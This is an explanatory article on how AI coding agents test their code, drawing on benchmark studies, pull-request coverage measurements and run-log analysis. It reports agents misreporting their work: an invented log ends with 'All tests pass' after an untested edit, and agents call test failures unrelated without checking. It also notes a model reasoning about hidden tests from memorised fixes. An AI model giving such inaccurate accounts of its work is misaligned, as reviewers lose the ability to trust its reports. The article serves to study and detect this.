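# Why AI coding agents test too little, and how to get them to write and run useful tests

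## What it means for a coding agent to test its work

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it reports that the task is finished. Developers give agents bug reports and feature requests and get changed code back. Programmers have long used tests, short pieces of code that run other code and check the result, to catch their own errors. Agents can write and run tests too, but often don't. Roughly half of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in which agents change code include no test changes. When an agent does test, its tests may never run the lines it changed, or may contain the same mistake as the code.

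### From issue to patch

A run begins with a copy of the project's code and an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request. The model works through a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, instructions and feedback (some researchers call this a "harness"). One nearly minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, a command line. The model sends one command at a time, and the scaffold runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model sends a fixed submission command, which ends the run. The patch is the difference between the code at the start of the run and the code at the end. The trajectory is the full log of the run, with the model's reasoning, its commands and their output.

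Testing can enter this loop at four points. Before editing anything, the agent can reproduce the bug with a small script. It can run the project's existing tests. It can write new tests for the behaviour it is about to change or has just changed. Finally, it can check the finished code on inputs that the issue didn't mention. The loop requires none of these steps, and *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent may run whatever checks it chooses or submit without running any.

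The scaffold's instructions do influence how an agent tests. The workflow that mini-SWE-agent recommends, which *Lita* (2025) reprints, has six steps: read the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the issue, edit the code, run the script again, test edge cases, and submit. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied this scaffold because it lets the model decide whether, when and how to test. The prompt in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), which follows another scaffold, OpenHands, is much more prescriptive. It has a separate phase for creating a test before any fix, in which the agent first looks at how the project's own tests are laid out, and a verification phase after the fix.

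Some benchmark prompts discourage agents from including tests in their patches. In one prompt printed in *ChainSWE* (2026), the user claims to have already dealt with the test files and asks for minimal changes to the other files. The mini-SWE-agent prompt in *Socratic-SWE* (2026) tells the agent to run visible tests but not modify them. An agent that follows either instruction will submit a patch without tests, though it may have tested a good deal with throwaway scripts. A benchmark patch without tests is therefore weak evidence that the agent failed to test. Missing tests matter more in a pull request, because the project's maintainers can't rerun a script that the agent deleted.

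### A function that averages a list

Suppose a project contains this function:

```python
def average(numbers):
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
```

A user reports that `average([])` crashes, because the function divides by a length of zero, and wants it to return `None` instead. A correct fix adds two lines:

```python
def average(numbers):
    if not numbers:
        return None
    return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)
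```

Here are three things an agent might run to check it:

```python
def test_empty_list():
    assert average([]) is None

def test_three_numbers():
    assert average([2, 4, 6]) == 4

print(average([]))
```

Each test contains an assertion, a statement that fails automatically if a condition is false. `test_empty_list` fails on the old code and passes on the new, which is evidence that the edit fixed the reported bug. `test_three_numbers` would catch an edit that broke ordinary averages, but it passes on both the old and new code, so it isn't evidence that the bug was fixed.

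The print statement crashes on the old code and displays `None` on the new code. That helps with diagnosis, but the script doesn't fail if the value is wrong. If the agent had written `return 0`, the script would have printed 0 and finished normally, and the error would have remained unless the model read the output and compared it with what the user wanted. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction in their analysis of test files, separating `print(result)`, which only shows a value, from `assert result == expected`, which checks it.

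Two standard measures of test quality are coverage and mutation testing. Coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Diff coverage, the share of added executable lines that at least one test runs, is more useful for judging a change. Mutation testing goes further by deliberately putting small faults into the code, such as changing `return None` to `return 0`, and counting how many the tests catch.

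| Check | On the old code | On the fixed code | Added lines it runs | Catches `return 0` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `test_empty_list` | fails | passes | 2 of 2 | yes |
| `test_three_numbers` | passes | passes | 1 of 2 | no |
| `print(average([]))` | crashes | displays `None` | 2 of 2 | no |

The bottom row is the reason coverage alone is a poor target. A line can run without anything checking what it did.

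An agent can under-test in three ways. It may submit its two-line change without writing a test for it. It may also fail to run the project's existing tests. For example, another part of the project might build a report and rely on the old crash to skip empty groups, with an existing test that covers this. The fix breaks the report, and an agent that never runs the project's tests won't find out. Finally, the agent may run tests that could not reveal the likely errors, as it would if it ran only `test_three_numbers`. This last failure is the hardest to spot in a log, because the log shows that the agent ran a test and that it passed.

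A worse problem is that a test can meet every measure above and still pass wrong code. Suppose the agent misreads the request, makes the function return 0, and writes `assert average([]) == 0`. This test fails on the old code, passes on the new code and runs both added lines. It would even catch a later change from `return 0` to `return None`. But the code is wrong, and the test passes it. This is called a false acceptance. Tao and colleagues argue that it happens because the same run produces both the patch and the test, so a single blind spot can affect both, and that asking that run for more tests may not help.

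They also give a real case from Django, a Python framework for building websites. An agent's first patch checked an argument's type only when the argument was non-empty, so it accepted an empty list. A separate agent, which had not seen the patch, wrote a test that required an error for that input, and the test failed. The repairing agent then changed the patch to skip the check only when the argument was missing, and the test passed.

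### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

Much of the research on agents' testing uses one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and its scoring rule determines what that research can show. To build the original *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, then ran the tests with and without the human fix. They kept only the 2,294 tasks where at least one test failed without the fix and passed with it.

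Many of them turned out to be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task. They flagged 38.3% for vague problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious flaw, then selected 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

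The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the human fix. It never sees the tests that decide its score, which are called hidden tests for that reason. After the agent submits its patch, the grading program takes a fresh copy of the old code, adds the human-written tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. It then checks the results against two lists. Fail-to-pass tests, like `test_empty_list`, fail before a correct change and pass after it. Pass-to-pass tests, like `test_three_numbers`, must pass both before and after, which helps catch patches that break something else. The task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure.

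The agent's own tests are on neither list. A run with a careful set of tests and a run with none get the same score if their patches behave alike. Testing can affect the score only by changing the code that the agent submits, and the score doesn't measure any value the tests would have had for later maintainers. This is a sensible way to grade repairs, but a finding such as "agents that wrote more tests resolved no more issues" therefore applies only to repair and leaves open whether the tests were worth having.

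The hidden tests are also flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is about one in six of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that was not in the issue. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue did not describe.

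OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tried could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks, so the models' training data had included those tasks. In one run, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from Django's release notes, decided to add it, and wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

These faults distort rankings of models more than comparisons of one model under two prompts, because the same bad tests and memorized fixes are present in both cases. But they can still bias such a comparison. A model that remembers the fix learns little from a test, so the benchmark may make testing look less useful than it would be on unfamiliar code.

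### Training on test results

Hidden tests can also supply a training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of further training, a model imitates chosen examples, such as logs of runs in which a stronger model tested well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Tao and colleagues used both in turn to train a model that writes tests.

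The form of reinforcement learning they used is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The model makes several attempts at the same task and each attempt gets a reward. In the basic version, training then converts each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

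Suppose a model makes eight attempts at fixing one bug, with a reward of 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 otherwise. If two succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of what the model did in the two successes and lowers it for the six failures. The older method that GRPO adapts needs a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how well an attempt should have gone. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory but requires more attempts per task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far larger groups than other methods, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.

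Rewarding only the final patch is an imprecise way to teach a model to test, for two reasons. First, if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every attempt's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Second, the basic version gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. Training then reinforces a pointless print statement in a successful run as much as the edit that fixed the bug, and it discourages a well-chosen test in a failed run along with everything else.

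Researchers report the results of such training as pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt, and sometimes as pass@8, the share it solves at least once in eight attempts.

### Test-driven development and early work on execution feedback

Programmers used tests to guide the writing of code long before language models existed. Kent Beck, who says he rediscovered test-driven development (TDD), demonstrated it to a colleague at a conference in October 1995. He published a book on it in 2002 and restated the method in *Canon TDD* in December 2023, tired of critics who attacked something else. The cycle has five steps: list the cases the new behaviour should handle, turn exactly one into a runnable test, change the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, tidy up if needed, and repeat until the list is empty. This is stricter than working test-first, which only means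 writing tests before the code they check, in any order or quantity. Turning the whole list into tests at the outset is test-first, but Beck considers it a mistake. He also considers it a mistake to write tests without assertions to raise coverage, or to copy the program's actual output into the test as the expected value, which removes the double check that made the test worth writing.

Before 2025, researchers working with language models mostly used test runs to choose or repair short programs. The models they used are long outdated, and the problems were usually single functions. The early Codex models often produced a correct solution among many samples but could not identify it. With one of them, 100 samples contained a correct solution for 77.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python exercises, while a single sample was correct 33.5% of the time. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang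 and colleagues, 2022) had the model write tests as well as solutions and ran every solution on every test. It grouped the solutions that passed exactly the same tests, scored each group by multiplying its number of solutions by the number of tests they passed, and took an answer from the top-scoring group. With a stronger Codex model, this raised pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single submitted answer, from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval. The method assumes that wrong solutions are wrong in different ways and so rarely agree. That assumption fails when the model repeatedly misreads a problem in the same way.

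Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, had a model repair its programs rather than choose among them. The model ran its program, explained the code line by line, and tried again. Accuracy rose by up to 12% where the benchmark supplied unit tests, and by 2–3% on a database-query task that had none.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write up to six tests per problem, run them, describe what had gone wrong, and retry. The success rate rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set of Python exercises. The difference came largely from wrong programs that passed the model's own tests. These made up 1.4% of passing programs on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP, and each one ended the run with a bug still in the code. The tests still helped on 50 hard Rust problems, where the full method solved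 68% and plain GPT-4 solved 60%. With the tests removed, the method solved only 52%, because the model could no longer tell when to stop and went on to damage correct programs.

Researchers still disagree about what an agent should do when its code fails its own test. *TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the model revise either the code or the test, because the test may be wrong. Tao and colleagues allow changes only to the code, so that the agent cannot pass by weakening the test.

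## Checking pull requests for tests and coverage

Measuring under-testing in delivered work means examining pull requests, because a benchmark score doesn't measure the tests an agent leaves behind. Three checks cover most of this: whether the pull request changed any test files, whether the project's tests run the lines the agent added, and whether the agent's own tests run any added lines that the existing tests missed. The first check takes seconds. The other two require building the project and running its tests, but they catch under-testing that a list of changed files can't show.

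Much of the research uses AIDev, a public dataset of about 933,000 GitHub pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code.

### Changed test files

Researchers usually recognize test files by name. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) counts a file as a test file if it is in a directory called `tests` or has "test" or "spec" as a separate part of its name, so `test_math.py` counts and `contest.py` doesn't. It excludes documentation and configuration formats such as Markdown and JSON. A changed test file may contain no new tests, because the agent may only have edited or deleted old ones. Comparing the names of the test functions before and after the change shows whether the agent added any.

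*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 4,882 pull requests from AIDev, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python, after discarding those that changed only comments or documentation text. Among the 4,387 that changed non-test code, 49.6% also changed test files, and the other 2,211 did not.

Not all of those 2,211 needed a test. Of the Java ones, 37.6% were labeled "documentation", even though they changed code files. The Python ones are more worrying, since 40.5% added features and 30.3% fixed bugs. Maintainers still merged 77% of the pull requests without test changes, compared with 62% of those with them. Pull requests with tests tend to be bigger, so this gap doesn't show that maintainers prefer untested code. Haque and colleagues found a median of 133 changed lines for Codex pull requests with tests and 39 for those without.

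Agents included tests more often as 2025 went on. In projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, Haque and colleagues found test files in 31% of agents' pull requests in January and 52% in July. But the two figures come from different mixes of agents. All 412 of the January pull requests came from Devin, while Codex, which first appears in the data in May, produced 9,089 of the roughly 13,100 in July. Part of the increase is still real, because Codex rose from 31% in May to 58% in July and Copilot from 35% to 44%, though Devin rose only from 31% to 34%. The overall figures also include documentation changes, which seldom need tests, so they aren't directly comparable with the 49.6% above.

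The result also depends on when the pull request is checked. For every agent except Codex, roughly a third of the pull requests with tests first touched at least one of their test files after the initial submission, often during review. Checking the initial submission shows what the agent did unprompted, which may differ from what the project received at merge.

### How to measure diff coverage

The second and third checks use diff coverage, which measures only the added lines. Whole-project coverage is a poor measure of whether new code has tests, because one change is a tiny part of the code. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) measured whole-project coverage before and after commits that added tests in three TypeScript projects. The agents' commits raised statement coverage by an average of 0.07 percentage points in one project, 0.03 in another and 0 in the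 third.

Dipongkor and colleagues measured diff coverage twice for each pull request. They first ran the project's entire test suite on the finished version, recording which lines ran. Then they undid the agent's changes to test files, left everything else alone, and ran the suite again. The code under test is identical in both runs, so the difference between them is what the agent's test changes contributed. For a Python project that keeps its tests in one folder, the procedure looks roughly like this:

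```
git diff BASE..HEAD -- tests/ > tests.patch
pytest --cov --cov-report=json:with.json
git apply -R tests.patch
pytest --cov --cov-report=json:without.json
```

`BASE` and `HEAD` stand for the versions before and after the pull request, and the commands run with the later version checked out. The last step is to look up each added line in the two coverage files.

Suppose an agent adds 40 executable lines, 30 in one file and 10 in another. With its tests removed, the existing tests run 6 of the 30 and 4 of the 10. Diff coverage is then 10/40, or 25%. (Averaging the two files' percentages would give 30%, because it lets the small file count as much as the large one. Dipongkor and colleagues add up the lines instead.) With the agent's tests put back, 14 of the 40 lines run:

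gain = 14/40 − 10/40 = 35% − 25% = 10 percentage points

So the agent's tests helped, but 26 of its 40 new lines still never ran.

An agent's tests can be useful even when the coverage gain is zero. If an existing test already called `average([])` without checking the result, adding `test_empty_list` would leave coverage unchanged, but it would be the only test to catch `return 0`. A large gain also doesn't show that the new code is correct. *Change And Cover* (2026) describes a tool that writes tests for uncovered lines in pull requests, on the assumption that the pull request is free of bugs. The tests are meant only to protect the code from being broken later. Finding a bug in the change itself would require knowing what the change was meant to do.

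It also helps to read the test results along with the coverage, because a test file that fails to load covers nothing. If the agent updated an old test to match new behaviour, undoing that update restores a version that may fail early and run fewer lines than it should, making the agent's contribution look bigger than it was.

### How much of agents' code the tests run

Dipongkor and colleagues ran this procedure on merged pull requests from projects with at least ten agent pull requests. The upper rows of the table cover every pull request they could measure, and the lower rows cover only those where the agent changed both code and tests.

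| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| **All measured pull requests** | 213 | 1,664 |
| Changed lines run by existing tests | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Same share in the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| **Pull requests with code and test changes** | 64 | 605 |
| Diff coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Diff coverage with them | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Average gain, in percentage points | 15.6 | 9.6 |
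| Pull requests with any gain | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so a passing run gave almost no information about the change. The agent's own tests raised average coverage, but more than three quarters of the Python pull requests that included test changes gained no coverage from them.

In 42.2% of the Java pull requests, existing tests already ran every added line, so coverage could not rise. This partly explains why the share with any gain was low. Of the rest, about half or more improved. New features, which existing tests are least likely to cover, improved most. Across 17 Java feature pull requests, diff coverage rose from 39.7% to 87.0%, and 14 of the 17 gained. In the other Java pull requests with no gain, agents often edited existing tests without adding any, and in total they deleted 82 tests and added 31.

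Existing coverage explains few of the Python cases, since only 8% of the pull requests without a gain had already reached full coverage. In 74.8% of the pull requests without a gain, the agent had written new tests, but they ran none of the added lines that the existing tests had missed. Dipongkor and colleagues did not establish why, but they found that 58.4% of added import lines in Python never ran, even with the agents' tests in place. Python runs the imports at the top of a file as soon as anything loads that file, so a missed import usually means that no test loaded it. The shortfall therefore seems to come more from whole files that the tests never loaded than from branches they skipped in files they did load. An agent could detect unloaded files before submitting by checking whether its new files appear in the coverage report.

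Error handling had some of the worst coverage in both languages. Tests missed 86.0% of the added lines in Java's try-catch blocks, which contain code that might fail and the response if it does, and 81.0% of the equivalent lines in Python. They also missed 67.5% of statements that raise an error in Java and 82.3% in Python. Ordinary Java code was covered much better, with only 16.1% of assignments missed, but the Java try-catch figure is based on just 43 lines. The Python figure is based on 1,356 lines, but the contrast there is much smaller because tests also missed 73.6% of method calls. A reviewer with limited time should still look at error paths first, because they rarely run in normal use and a mistake in one can stay hidden for a long time.

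These numbers have several limitations. Codex wrote about 80% of the Java pull requests and 72% of the Python ones in the researchers' initial collection, so the results describe Codex more than agents in general. The researchers could build and measure only 10 of 14 Java projects and 34 of 55 Python projects. The Java projects they could measure were also much smaller than the rest of the sample, with a median of 29,000 lines of code against 102,000. The AIDev pull requests date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Pull requests also leave out any throwaway scripts the agent ran, which only the run log would show.

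### Human pull requests as a baseline

Programmers skip tests too, so agents' test rates need to be compared with people's. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,582 AIDev pull requests involving agents with 3,122 by people, in four programming languages. Tests appeared in 42.9% of the pull requests involving agents and 40.0% of those by people. The difference is statistically significant but too small to matter much.

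That comparison pooled pull requests from many projects, which can mislead badly if agents and people work in different places. Imagine one project that is strict about tests and another that is lax:

| Invented example | Human pull requests | With tests | Agent pull requests | With tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict project | 900 | 80% | 100 | 85% |
| Lax project | 100 | 30% | 900 | 40% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 75% | 1,000 | 44.5% |

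The agents include tests more often in each project, but they look far worse overall because most of their work is in the project that is lax about testing.

A milder version of this appears in real data. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study published by the same group in October 2026, covers 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects from January 2025 to April 2026. Every project had at least ten pull requests with signs of agent involvement and ten without. When all projects are pooled, the two groups again look about the same, with test changes in 60.1% of agent-supported pull requests and 59.4% of human ones. The researchers then compared the groups within each project, at equal size of change. For a 50-line change in a typical project, their model predicts test changes in 56.4% of agent-supported pull requests and 43.8% of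 human ones. The odds of including tests (the chance of including them divided by the chance of not including them) are 1.65 times as high for the agent-supported group.

Pooling the projects hid this difference because agents did more of their work in projects that test less. Pooling also reversed the result for the share of changed lines that belonged to tests, among pull requests that changed both code and tests. The pooled share was slightly higher for people (52.7%, against 51.7% for agents), but within a typical project it was 5.8 percentage points higher for agents.

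The within-project comparison deserves more weight than the pooled ones, but its results varied a lot between projects. Agent-supported pull requests included tests more often in 272 of the 391 projects and less often in 114. The study also can't separate the agent's effect from that of the people working with it. A developer may have asked for the tests or given the agent the tasks that were easiest to test, and a reviewer may have insisted on tests before merging.

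The same study measured coverage in the 95 projects where the researchers could run the tests. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, its statistical model predicts that tests run 51.3% of the new lines in agent-supported work and 48.1% in human work. The uncertainty ranges from agents being about 3 points worse to about 9 points better. People also leave about half of their new lines unrun, even when they change the tests, so matching human practice is a low bar. Both figures are far below the 86.1% that Dipongkor and colleagues report for Java. The two teams calculated their averages differently and used very different samples (64 pull requests in one case, thousands in the other), so a team should measure its own project before relying on either study's numbers.

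Agents maintain existing tests less than people do. In a typical project, agent-supported pull requests are about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely than people's to add a new test, but 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing one and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. Milanese and colleagues suggest that adding a test is self-contained, whereas changing one requires working out what it was for. If that pattern continues, test suites will accumulate obsolete tests that people will have to remove. None of the three checks above would catch this, so reviewers need to check separately whether any existing tests should have changed along with the code.

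### Mocks and the quality of the tests

In most comparisons, agents' tests hold up reasonably well against people's. Milanese and colleagues found that 6.4% of the test functions added in agent-supported pull requests contained no explicit check of the result, against 10.6% in human ones. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) analysed Python test files from AIDev without running them. Agents' files tried almost twice the variety of awkward inputs, such as zero or an empty list. They also contained more features that can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next, such as reading files or using random numbers. This was another pooled comparison, so some of the difference may come from the projects. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports that when people explicitly ask agents for unit tests, the agents' tests can catch more deliberately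 planted faults than human-written ones.

One specific worry is excessive mocking. A mock is a stand-in that replaces a real component during a test and returns whatever the test tells it to. Mocks are useful when the real thing is slow or unpredictable, such as a payment service on the internet. They do harm when they replace the code that needed testing. Suppose the project from the earlier example has a report that leaves out empty groups, and an agent writes this test for it after changing `average`:

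```python
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_report_skips_empty_group():
    with patch("report.average", return_value=None):
        assert build_report({"north": []}) == {}
```

The test never runs the real `average`, although it appears to check the report and the new function together. It would pass even if the agent had written `return 0` or the function still crashed. Diff coverage exposes this problem because it shows that the added lines in `average` weren't run. It wouldn't expose a test that runs the new code but replaces everything the code depends on with stand-ins. Such a test can keep passing after the real components have changed and the program has stopped working.

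*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) looked for mocks in more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made during 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. It searched the changed test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

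The difference is smaller when agents are compared with people in the same project. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, which the researchers class as a small effect. In 282 projects with less agent activity, it was 27% against 24%, a negligible effect. For Java, Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in how often new tests create mocks, but their estimate was imprecise and left out mocks shared by a group of tests. None of these counts separate sensible mocks from harmful ones. Agents probably mock somewhat more than people in some languages, but the evidence doesn't yet show that this makes their tests worse.

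Projects can include guidance on mocks in the instruction files that agents read at the start of a session, but few do. When Hora and Robbes searched GitHub in October 2025, about 102,000 of 112,000 such files for Claude Code mentioned tests, but only 13,000 mentioned mocks. One project, browser-use, tells agents never to mock anything except the language model. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits there that added mocks, and two of them appeared to break the rule.

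## Reading run logs to see what an agent checked

The run log records what a pull request leaves out, including scripts the agent deleted, its runs of the existing tests, and any failures it saw and ignored. Because the log is in chronological order, it can also show that the tests passed before a later edit broke the code.

Here is an invented log, much shortened, of a run that fixes `average`:

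```
1  python repro.py              ZeroDivisionError
2  edit stats.py                add "if not numbers: return None"
3  python repro.py              None
4  pytest tests/test_stats.py   12 passed
5  edit stats.py                change the condition to "numbers == []"
6  final report                 "Fixed. All tests pass."
```

In this run, the agent reproduced the bug, confirmed the fix and ran one file of existing tests. The pull request would show only a two-line change and no tests, so a reviewer might conclude that the agent hadn't tested at all. The main problem is that the edit in step 5 brought the crash back for empty tuples, and the agent ran no tests after it. An empty tuple, `()`, is not equal to an empty list, so `average(())` returned `None` after step 2 but crashes again after step 5. The final report is also misleading, because the agent ran only one test file, and ran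 it before the edit in step 5.

Five questions cover most of what a log can reveal about testing:

| Question | What to look for | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests ran? | Commands that run new tests, existing tests or scripts | Only a build ran, or the test command found no tests |
| When? | The last test run and the last edit to the code | The edit came after the test |
| With what result? | The full output | The agent filtered the output, or called a failure unrelated without checking |
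| Against which requirement? | A check for each thing the user asked for | A requirement has no check, or the expected value came from the program's own output |
| Does the final report match? | The command behind each claim | "All tests pass" after a run of one file |

You can answer the first two questions with a short script that picks out test commands and edits. The third requires reading the output, because a command's exit code (zero for success, anything else for failure) doesn't show whether a printed value was right. The fourth takes the most work, since someone has to list the requirements and find a check for each one.

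### What six models wrote and ran

Chen and colleagues took 3,000 public logs, one from each of six models on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A program picked out the new Python test files and the commands that ran them. In the table, the last three columns are averages over the runs that produced at least one test file. (Earlier versions of the paper give different figures.)

| Model | Issues resolved | Runs with new test files | Test files | Assertions | Prints of runtime values |
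|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.5 | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | 1.6 | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.6 | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.2 | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.7 | 3.5 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files in 12 of its 500 runs and still resolved far more issues than Kimi K2 Thinking, which wrote them in nearly every run. The models differ in many other ways, and a stronger model may need less help from tests, so this comparison doesn't show that testing is useless.

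The 2.4% measures how often GPT-5.2 created new test files, so the other 97.6% of its patches weren't necessarily untested. The program counted a file only if the agent wrote it whole and gave it a name such as `test_average.py`. It didn't count short checks typed directly on the command line, runs of the project's existing tests, or a script with a name like `repro.py`, as in the invented log. Finding out how often the model tested would require searching the logs for these other kinds of check too.

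The amount of testing is also a poor sign of success within a single model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 84.9% of the runs that resolved the issue and 79.7% of those that didn't. Across all six models, agents that wrote test files ran them an average of 4.8 times on resolved issues and 6.5 times on unresolved ones. The most likely explanation is that hard issues lead to both more testing and more failures.

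On average, the first test file appeared about 40% of the way through a run and the last about 80%. These positions are based only on step counts, so they can't show whether a test came before or after the fix. To determine the order, the reader has to compare the test commands with the edits.

The contents of the files matter more than their number. Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 prints of runtime values and 8,796 assertions, about five prints per assertion, in the files from the five models that wrote enough tests to analyse. Between 70% and 78% of the prints displayed a concrete value, such as a function's result. Depending on the model, roughly 8% to 31% of the commands that ran these files ended with a failure code. Because the files contain so few assertions, the runs without a failure code may show only that nothing crashed. A failure code is also ambiguous, because a missing package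 produces one just as a failed assertion does.

Between 51.5% and 59.7% of each model's assertions required one exact value, as in `assert average([2, 4, 6]) == 4`. Only 3.5% to 9.2% accepted a range or an approximate value, or checked for an expected error. The scarcity of checks for expected errors fits Dipongkor and colleagues' finding that tests in pull requests rarely ran the error-handling code. Beck warns against copying a test's expected value from the program's own output. A reader can often tell from the log whether the agent did this, by checking whether the value appeared in the output before the agent wrote the test.

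### Earlier mistakes that agents didn't notice

A SWE-bench task ends after one patch, but developers usually ask for further changes. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 73 tasks in which an agent builds one feature in 2 to 10 stages, each time extending its own earlier code. Hidden tests check the code after every stage, but the agent never learns the result, and the code from a failed stage stays in place. Ten agents attempted all the tasks and passed 62.7% of first stages, but the complete feature worked at the end in only 28.5% of runs. For the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%.

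Part of this drop occurs because a feature with several stages gives an agent more chances to fail. The results after a failure are more relevant to testing. Agents passed the fail-to-pass tests in 70.2% of the stages that followed a passed stage, but in only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Task difficulty doesn't explain the gap, which was nearly as large (72.6% versus 29.0%) when Wang and colleagues compared agents working on the same stage of the same task.

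In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error, according to the majority label from three language models that read the logs. One of the researchers labelled 60 of these stages without seeing the models' answers and agreed on 56. Agents noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so finding the error seems to be a bigger obstacle than fixing it.

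The 95% figure excludes mistakes that the agent caught and fixed within a stage, because a stage fails only if an error survives the agent's checks at the time. It is therefore not the share of all mistakes that agents miss. But agents seldom find a surviving error later, because their tests rarely cover earlier requirements, so a reviewer of a follow-up task should look in the log for tests of the earlier requests as well as the new one.

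### Passing tests that missed the requirement

Wang and colleagues also recorded how each of the 2,630 stages ended. The last test command passed in 73.8% of them and failed in 14.0%. The remaining 12% or so ended with no test run, a command that found no tests, or an unclear result.

Many stages with test runs still lacked relevant tests. The agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion (a behaviour the request required) in 68.4% of stages, and this share ranged from 30.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 84.8% for GLM-5.3. In the other stages, the checks covered only some of the criteria, tested internal details, or tested no behaviour.

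The next table shows how well these signs in the log predicted the hidden fail-to-pass result. The right-hand column compares agents on the same stage of the same task, which removes differences in difficulty.

| What the log showed | Passed hidden tests | Passed, comparing like with like |
|---|---|---|
| Last test passed | 52.7% | 52.9% |
| Last test failed | 45.2% | 47.9% |
| Checks exercised all criteria | 54.9% | 50.4% |
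| Checks exercised only some criteria | 42.1% | 38.5% |

A passing final test was barely informative, because 50.4% of all stages passed the hidden tests anyway. After a failed stage it was misleading, since only 24.5% of the stages that ended with a passing test were correct. Checking every criterion was a better guide, associated with a gap of about 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for a passing final test. A reviewer who can check only one thing is therefore better off checking what the tests covered than whether they passed. Even so, almost half of the stages with full coverage of the criteria failed.

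In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its changes or existed before them. It had run the same test on the stage's starting code to confirm this in only 23 of those 321 stages. The explanation may often have been right, since 45.2% of the stages ending in failure passed the hidden tests. But checking is easy in Git, where `git stash` sets uncommitted edits aside so that an existing test can run on the original code, and `git stash pop` restores them.

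Some wrong code passed tests that seemed thorough. In 239 stages, the code failed the hidden tests even though the agent had inherited no earlier failure, its checks had exercised every criterion, and its last test had passed. In 54.4% of these stages the agent had used faulty logic or misread the request, and in another 24.3% it had missed a case or finished only part of the work. In a sample of 60 such stages, the agent could have known about the first requirement that its code failed. The written requirements stated it outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

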